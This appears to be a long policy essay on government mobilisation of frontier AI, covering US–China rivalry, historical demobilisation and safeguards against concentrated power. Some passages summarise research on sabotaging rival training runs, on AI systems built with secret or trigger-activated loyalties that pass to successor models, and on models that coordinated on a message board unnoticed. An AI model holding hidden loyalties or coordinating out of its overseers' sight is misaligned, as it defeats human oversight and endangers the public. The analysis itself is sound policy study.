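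The new system differs mainly in its use of competition and of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which had no equivalent in the time of Zhou Enlai's commission. Under the plan, the state can invite rival teams to work on the same problem, and it will explore prizes and subsidies that it pays only after a project succeeds. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while these companies turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

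The results so far are mixed. A national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. By 2023 SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. But a Wuhan chip company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan collapsed without producing anything, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the national fund. The Wuhan failure fits Cheng and Lim's view better than the idea of lockstep, because local officials pursuing a national goal had backed a company that had no means of reaching it.

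In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. Command over resources may achieve less here than it did for China's 1964 atomic bomb, because a chip factory has to produce millions of chips with few defects, while a bomb has to work only once. But the state can tolerate costs that would ruin a commercial manufacturer.

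The American and Chinese governments each give a partial account of the gap between their chip industries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it wanted to build its own, and that it was probably "many years behind". *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster. Both accounts can be right, since a protected industry can grow quickly and still be far from the frontier.

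### When Beijing might nationalise a laboratory

The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- A laboratory becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or large-scale unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
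- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Laboratories escape control of their computing by using foreign clouds, overseas data centres or foreign ownership structures.

Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licences, compulsory access to models or direct instructions, and change ownership only if these failed. A single event can also weaken one of the conditions and strengthen another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will train less abroad, which should ease Beijing's worry about losing control of them, but compute will also become scarcer, which will give officials a reason to ration it.

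Beijing has held back from taking over China's AI laboratories mainly because a takeover could ruin them. The laboratories depend on commercial customers and on skilled researchers who want room to experiment. The Asia Society says that a growing share of their revenue comes from outside China, and some of those customers would leave a laboratory run by a ministry. The researchers also have other options. Of the 52 people in WireScreen's count, 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing research laboratory, before moving to start-ups, universities or rival companies. Chinese planning documents emphasise pay, mobility and support for private firms, which suggests that officials understand the risk.

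China's bomb scientists could not leave for a private employer, and the state was their only customer. A government that expected superintelligence within a year might treat AI researchers the same way. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing is more likely in ordinary conditions to err by gradually adding so many controls that it drives out initiative. It identifies the opposite danger in the United States, where a crisis could force a rushed takeover with doubtful legal authority.

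### How each side's precautions alarm the other

In a "security dilemma", one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well. The NSA can use Mythos to find flaws in American networks and repair them, or to find flaws in Chinese networks and break in, and Beijing cannot see which it is doing.

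The chip dispute has developed in roughly this order:

1. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, saying it wanted to keep them from the Chinese military.
2. Beijing took the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its whole economy, and directed money and state buyers towards domestic chips.
3. American officials saw a state-directed industry and treated more of its companies as military ones. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies.
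4. Washington tightened the controls again in November, this time covering chips that Chinese firms only rent.
5. Chinese officials gained another reason to pool the computing power they have and to bring the laboratories closer to the state.

A sensible official could defend each of these steps, and the sequence could continue even if neither government wants a race. A merger of either side's leading laboratories would be a much larger step, because the rival would have to guess whether the merger was meant for safety or dominance.

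In 2026 China and the United States each found evidence for their fears in the other's dealings with AI companies. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the engineers Anthropic placed inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's principles limit the use of a strategic technology. American analysts often describe Chinese laboratories as nationalised in all but name. The Cairo Review replies that there is no evidence that these laboratories are deeply involved in China's arms industry. That is fair as to the public record, but China's military work is so secret that the lack of evidence proves little.

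Each side also claims to be ahead. Before the September summit, Chinese state media said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, Asia Times reported. Bessent said after the November summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same month, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group, signed a declaration on protecting technology supply chains. Science and Technology Daily condemned the declaration as bloc politics and called its principles weak compared with an AI industry that already depends on developers, factories and markets in many countries.

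American controls may even help Chinese laboratories win customers abroad. A foreign company that saw Washington restrict Fable 5 at short notice has a reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download and keep.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear could stabilise this rivalry. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They write that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, for example by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher. A state that rushed to gain this monopoly could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.

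Rivals also have the means to sabotage a state's AI projects, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. They could secretly corrupt a training run, disable equipment with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. If every government knows this, none should dare to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

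One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a saboteur must notice the danger and act before the other side succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI took months to discover that its own models were sharing a message board, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

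China's bomb programme shows how hard it can be to predict when a rival will succeed, even when there is a large physical site to watch. In August 1964 American analysts could see that a test site in western China was almost ready, but they thought a test that year was unlikely because they did not believe China had enough plutonium. China tested a bomb in October, using uranium instead.

A rival would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. The Cairo Review predicts that AI will take over its own improvement gradually, with no single event like the first atomic test to mark the change. A government that acts early might attack an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits for certainty, the developer may already have copied the weights to several places. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the open-ended problems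 that technical work alone cannot solve.

Finally, sabotage could start a war. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear plants before China had nuclear weapons, but in September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre today would hit a nuclear power on its own soil. A hidden cyberattack is less dangerous, but it may delay a rival by only a few weeks. A government that discovered one would probably move its AI work to guarded sites under military command, so sabotage meant to prevent a national project could help to create one.

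Despite these objections, the threat could still deter, since a president who thinks there is a one in five chance of losing a $100 billion data centre has a reason to hesitate. The theory is weaker as a description of a stable system, because it relies on both sides seeing clearly and judging the same moment in the same way. It also suggests that merging the laboratories could increase the risk of attack, because a rival might find it easier to justify attacking one openly declared project than several companies with millions of customers.

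### The talks and proposals of 2026

The alternative is for rivals to agree on limits. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead to build a global AI oversight system, possibly including China and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments had agreed on much less by December 2026.

| Measure | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue (September) | Official talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Any commitment to limit AI |
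| US–China incident channel (September) | A line of communication for AI incidents | A definition of an incident, or rules on when to notify |
| Shenzhen understanding (November) | Human involvement in major military actions | A meaning for "major", or a way to check |
| Manchester Compact (proposed in November) | Four broad guardrails | Signatories, limits on development, enforcement |

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May, mainly because of alarm over Mythos, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They set up an AI dialogue and an AI safety channel during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Xinhua, the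 Chinese state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" in its own account (*Urgent*, 2026). According to both accounts, the governments were to hold another round of the dialogue by the end of November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts thought the working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

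The channel could be useful even without precise rules. If an AI system attacked a power grid by accident, a quick call might persuade the victim that nobody had ordered it. But this would work only if the caller admitted the failure to a rival and the rival believed the explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who approves hundreds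 of targets an hour on a computer's advice would be involved enough to satisfy it. The meeting also left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents openly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Prime Minister Andy Burnham justified the plan by warning that AI might soon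 improve itself without human direction, but none of the guardrails would require anyone to stop work on self-improving AI.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for this than a group of allies. The United States may still resist. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that American officials would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Burnham could partly avoid that objection by relying on existing institutes, and he has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. He has made less progress at home because his government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

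None of these measures deals with the size of training runs, the division of chips or state control of developers, so a government could honour them all and still merge its laboratories. The Cairo Review proposes a narrow agenda that would come closer to addressing these issues, including advance notice of models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities and common standards for protecting model weights. It expects Washington to object that cooperation must not transfer technology, and Beijing to object that safety must not become a cover for containment. To reassure each other about a national project, the two governments would also have to let each other inspect some of their most closely guarded data centres, which neither has offered to do.

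## How mobilisations end and who keeps the power

A government that mobilised AI development because of a threat from China would need a way to stop once the threat passed or proved smaller than feared. The United States ended most of its emergency controls within about two years of the end of each world war, but it kept control of the atomic bomb.

| Wartime control | Who wanted it to end | What ended | What stayed with the state |
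|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Shareholders who still owned the lines | Federal operation, in March 1920 | Wider regulation, and the power to take the lines again in wartime |
| War Production Board | Manufacturers and consumers | Most controls by the end of August 1945 | Some 60 orders on scarce goods, under a new agency |
| Government factories | Firms that hoped to buy them | Most public ownership, over about ten years | A reserve of military plants |
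| Atomic bomb | Almost nobody | Army control, at the end of 1946 | A monopoly on weapons, nuclear material and secret data |

### Returning the railways and lifting production controls

A 1918 law let the U.S. government keep the railways for up to 21 months after a peace treaty was ratified. This was a poor end date, because the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles and the 21 months never began. William McAdoo had asked for five more years of federal control, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress chose neither, and its *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control at one minute past midnight on 1 March.

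The companies got their lines back under closer supervision. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, could now set minimum rates, oversee the railways' finances and regulate mergers, according to the encyclopedia article *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act*. The president also kept his power under the 1916 law to take over transport in wartime. The 1920 act also gave anyone with a claim arising from federal operation up to two years to sue a government agent. A law on emergency control of AI could give companies and customers a similar right to sue.

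In the Second World War, the argument over ending controls began well before victory. In June 1944 Donald Nelson announced that manufacturers could build one working model of a planned peacetime product, buy machine tools and, with local approval, use spare materials to make civilian goods. The armed services objected that munitions output was behind schedule and that workers would leave for civilian jobs.

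*Postlude to War*, the demobilisation section of the Budget Bureau's history, sides with Nelson and says the forces' supplies were never inadequate. James Byrnes approved the plan but delayed the local approvals until 15 August and gave manpower officials a strong say in them. The services asked Roosevelt to remove Nelson, who soon left on a mission to China. His successor, Julius Krug, kept the plan, but the German counter-attack in December stopped it almost completely until the spring.

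Within about two weeks of Japan's surrender, the War Production Board abolished most priority controls and the Controlled Materials Plan. Truman's executive order *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board* (1945) closed the board on 3 November and gave its remaining powers to a smaller successor.

The board closed so quickly partly because Krug thought its authority covered only war production, and partly because its staff wanted to leave. Many were businessmen on loan, and large numbers had resigned in the summer of 1944, when victory in Europe looked close. Officials responsible for prices had wanted to keep more of the production controls until goods were plentiful. The rise in consumer prices of about 18 per cent in 1946 supports their view, though most price controls also lapsed that year.

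### Selling the factories

The government's war plants were equivalent to about a quarter of the country's prewar industrial capacity. Some planners wanted to keep them to guarantee employment and limit the power of big business. The U.S. Congress (1944) chose to sell them and, in the Surplus Property Act, told agencies to get as close to fair value as possible. Congress also wanted to avoid strengthening monopolies, and gave preference to public bodies, veterans, farmers and small firms. These aims conflicted, and the three-member board in charge disagreed so often that Congress replaced it with a single administrator in July 1945.

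The US government used the disposal of its wartime aluminium plants to increase competition. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war and had built many of the plants, but officials sold or leased them to its rivals. After Henry Kaiser's company bought three, Time put annual capacity at 275,000 tons for Alcoa, 190,000 for Reynolds and 130,000 for Kaiser, which left Alcoa with less than half of the three firms' total. Other plant sales did little for competition or the taxpayer. U.S. Steel, already the largest steelmaker, paid $47.5 million for a plant in Utah that had cost about $200 million.

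The government did not sell its synthetic rubber plants until 1955, and it never sold all its industrial facilities. According to *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions*, the Defense Department still had 131 industrial facilities in March 1977, and private contractors ran 80 of them.

A government could sell public data centres in the same way, perhaps to laboratories too small to build their own. It would have to sell quickly, before the chips lost their value. Returning a model would be harder than returning a factory, because the laboratory could not easily check whether officials had kept a copy.

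### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The bomb had no earlier owner who could demand it back. Its contractors had agreed to leave, and few people in Washington thought a private company should make nuclear weapons. The political argument was over which part of the state should control them. A War Department bill in October 1945 would have given military officers a large role. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Congress adopted a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon that put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the Army at the end of the year.

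The act ended military management but made the wartime monopoly permanent. The commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. Information about weapons, nuclear material and its use for power became "restricted data", which was secret unless the commission released it, even if a private researcher had discovered it without government help.

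Congress slowly loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. Companies could own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, but weapons stayed with the state. The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted the nuclear industry until Congress split the agency up in 1974.

Frontier AI resembles the railways in some ways and the bomb in others. The laboratories have shareholders and millions of customers who would press for a return to private control, as those of the railways did. But if officials came to see the models as weapons, they would have the same reasons for secrecy and permanent control as they had with the bomb in 1946. A government might then return the consumer products and keep the most capable models. A law that treated discoveries about AI as secret from the start would be particularly hard to reverse, because outsiders could not judge whether the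 secrecy was still necessary.

### Why the bomb programme did not stop

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb. In late November 1944, an American scientific intelligence team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was still at an early stage. Leslie Groves, the project's director, wanted more proof, and the team confirmed the finding in Germany the following spring. The American project continued at full speed and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

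By then the bomb's purpose had changed. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use it against Japan, so the news from Strasbourg did not remove the military case for finishing it. Officials also thought it might help them deal with the Soviet Union. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed after costing so much. Cancelling it just before it produced a weapon would have been even harder to explain to Congress.

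Secrecy kept most of the staff out of the decision, since few knew about the bomb, let alone the intelligence from Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left in December 1944. Security officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why. He later recalled that other scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific.

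Finishing the bomb may still have been right, since the United States was still at war with Japan, but this history suggests that a national AI project would not stop merely because its original reason had gone. If American intelligence found that China was years behind, the project's leaders could justify continuing by pointing to another rival, a scientific goal or the money already spent. A rule requiring a fresh decision when the main threat changes would at least make them state the new reason openly.

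### Does each crisis leave government larger?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to where it would otherwise have been, because people get used to the new powers and interest groups form around them. This is called the ratchet effect, after a wheel that turns only one way. His publisher, the Independent Institute, says in a summary that national crises eroded the traditional barriers to government growth and left lasting legacies.

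American tax history supports him. About 4 million people paid federal income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. In 1943 Congress made employers deduct the tax from wages, and they still do. Federal spending supports him less strongly. It rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent in 1948. The larger lasting rise came with the Korean War and the Cold War.

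Comparisons between countries raise a bigger problem. In a critique published by Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had only a mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914.

Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested the theory on Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century. If there is a ratchet, the government's share of the economy should rise more in bad times than it falls in good ones. They found some sign of this asymmetry between the wars. It was stronger in Britain after 1948, but there it came from fast spending growth in good years, contrary to the theory. They concluded that the ratchet was not a general cause of government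 growth. *Crises and government* (2018) partly supports Higgs, finding that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten.

These studies mostly measure spending, whereas Higgs cares at least as much about the scope of government power, which is harder to measure. The secrecy rules of 1946 cost little but gave officials great authority. The War Production Board counts against a simple version of his theory, because it disappeared almost completely. But within five years of its closure, Congress modelled many provisions of the Defense Production Act on wartime laws, as Nicastro (2024) notes. A mobilisation can therefore leave the next president a tested set of powers even if all its agencies close.

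### How a national AI project could concentrate power

Higgs describes governments that gain power over decades. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about a much faster danger, in which a few people, or even one, use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

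The most basic risk is that AI could replace people who might refuse an order. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose forces were obedient machines would not face that problem. Forethought thinks such forces could arise by accident, for instance if a military rushed to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. It does not expect governments to build them openly for a coup.

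AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of a project could order an AI workforce to build the next generation of models so that they appear to serve everyone but are loyal to him. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to their successors, including systems the military later bought. Researchers have trained simple models whose aims stay hidden until a particular signal appears, but no sophisticated version that can survive expert testing is known to exist.

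The third danger is exclusive access. Now, many employees can use a laboratory's best models, and the public gets restricted versions months later. If AI takes over the research, a project will need fewer staff, and its leaders may keep the strongest models to themselves on security grounds. A few people could then have much better advice, hacking tools and weapons research than the courts, Congress or the rest of the military.

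A single national project would worsen all three. Outsiders would lack the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties, and no rival systems of similar ability could monitor them. The military would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect everything it used. Without competitors, the project would also have less commercial reason to share its best models. Forethought therefore advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

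The argument covers ways a coup could happen but includes no estimate of how likely one is. It depends on AI abilities far beyond those of 2025, and the military routes mostly require armed forces to hand much of the fighting over to machines. Exclusive access to advanced AI requires neither robots nor a fully automated army, so it is the more immediate concern. Secrecy on the Manhattan Project had already weakened the check that staff provide, because workers who did not know what they were working on could not refuse to do it on those grounds.

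### The case against leaving it to the companies

Private laboratories could concentrate power too. Segal warns that firms with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, influence politics or develop new weapons to seize power. Well before that, they could set standards that governments have to accept, or cut off weaker countries' access to models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and in a company like Anthropic most shareholders can't either. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems.

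In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh sets out the four plans that the project's staff use to compare strategies.

| Plan | Who directs development | What happens in the race |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developers work within limits set by an American–Chinese agreement | Both countries slow down and verify that the other has done so |
| B | The US government, with willing laboratories | The United States builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages uncooperative rivals and spends the lead on safety research |
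| C | One or a few companies that are somewhat worried about safety | They gather computing power to get ahead, then slow down |
| D | Companies racing each other | The leader is not worried about safety, though a few employees work on it |

Marsh says Plan B would concentrate power much more than Plan A, since leaders could claim that strategy required exclusive access and that transparency would slow the country down. Marsh still prefers Plan B to Plans C and D, which have so little public oversight that Marsh expects at least one company to rush towards a superintelligence that nobody controls. Marsh also considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger comes from laboratory leaders acting in secret. This position rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it shows that someone can fear concentrated power and still want more government involvement.

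Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, may be politically unstable. One reader objected that it never considers the government taking over the AI companies, even though an election campaign about AI would reward the candidate with the most drastic solution. The reader also doubted that leaders who believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

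The state and the companies are dangerous in different ways. A government already has an army and can make its project secret by law, while a company has no army or power to classify its work, and the state can investigate it, regulate it or break it up. The danger of concentrated power would be greatest if one small group ran both the only frontier laboratory and the government that is supposed to supervise it. Forethought therefore prefers partnerships to nationalisation, with contracts that let either side veto a particularly dangerous project or use. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a company outside the state can still say no to a military customer, and that such a veto can cause the customer real trouble.

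### Safeguards and their wartime equivalents

End dates have the best record. The 1920 act returned the railways to their owners on a fixed day, and the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953. In each case Congress had either named a day or would have had to act to keep the power, and owners wanted the controls gone. End dates work less well when officials and industry both like a programme. Congress has kept renewing the surviving titles of the Defense Production Act for more than 70 years, and the Congressional Research Service lists four sections that never expire. Anyone setting an end date for an AI project would also have to decide what happens to copied weights and secret research, and choose a date early enough to matter if AI is advancing quickly.

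Legislative oversight worked for ordinary war production. Senator Truman's committee held hearings and exposed waste. Its November 1943 report, in the U.S. Senate's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1943), looked ahead to peace, covering the ending of contracts and the sale of government plants. But oversight failed in the case most relevant to AI. In 1943, Truman's investigators began asking about the Hanford works, a huge plant under construction in Washington state that would later make plutonium for the bomb. The secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and he agreed.

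Congress corrected this in 1946 with a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members had a legal right to full information. Marsh proposes a similar small joint committee for AGI, perhaps lasting two years, with its own expert staff, access to secrets and the power to summon laboratory leaders. The atomic committee was well informed and powerful, but it became an advocate for the programme it supervised, and McMahon himself pressed for the hydrogen bomb. The short term Marsh suggests might reduce that risk.

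Requiring several people or governments to agree also has a wartime precedent. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. American officials asked for that consent, and Britain gave it on 4 July 1945, but the rule restrained nobody because the British government also wanted to use the bomb. Congress then cut off most nuclear cooperation in the 1946 act, and McMahon later said he had not known about the agreement. A secret promise between leaders is therefore a weak model. Forethought's other proposals would be harder to ignore. They include buying military AI from several independent developers and requiring more than one official to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

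Protected dissent succeeded at the War Production Board but failed in the Manhattan Project. Robert Nathan's economists at the board told the generals that the military's programme was impossible and forced a cut. They had their own figures, access to the decision-makers and a chairman who let them argue. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused to surrender. They sent it through official channels, where Groves delayed it, and Truman never saw it.

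A right to object is of little use if the person being criticised controls whether objections reach their superiors. An AI project would need a channel to Congress or an independent board that its director could not close. The channel would only help if people inside the project still knew what was happening. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup, but a leader who controlled the training could remove this feature, so independent auditors would have to check that it was still there.
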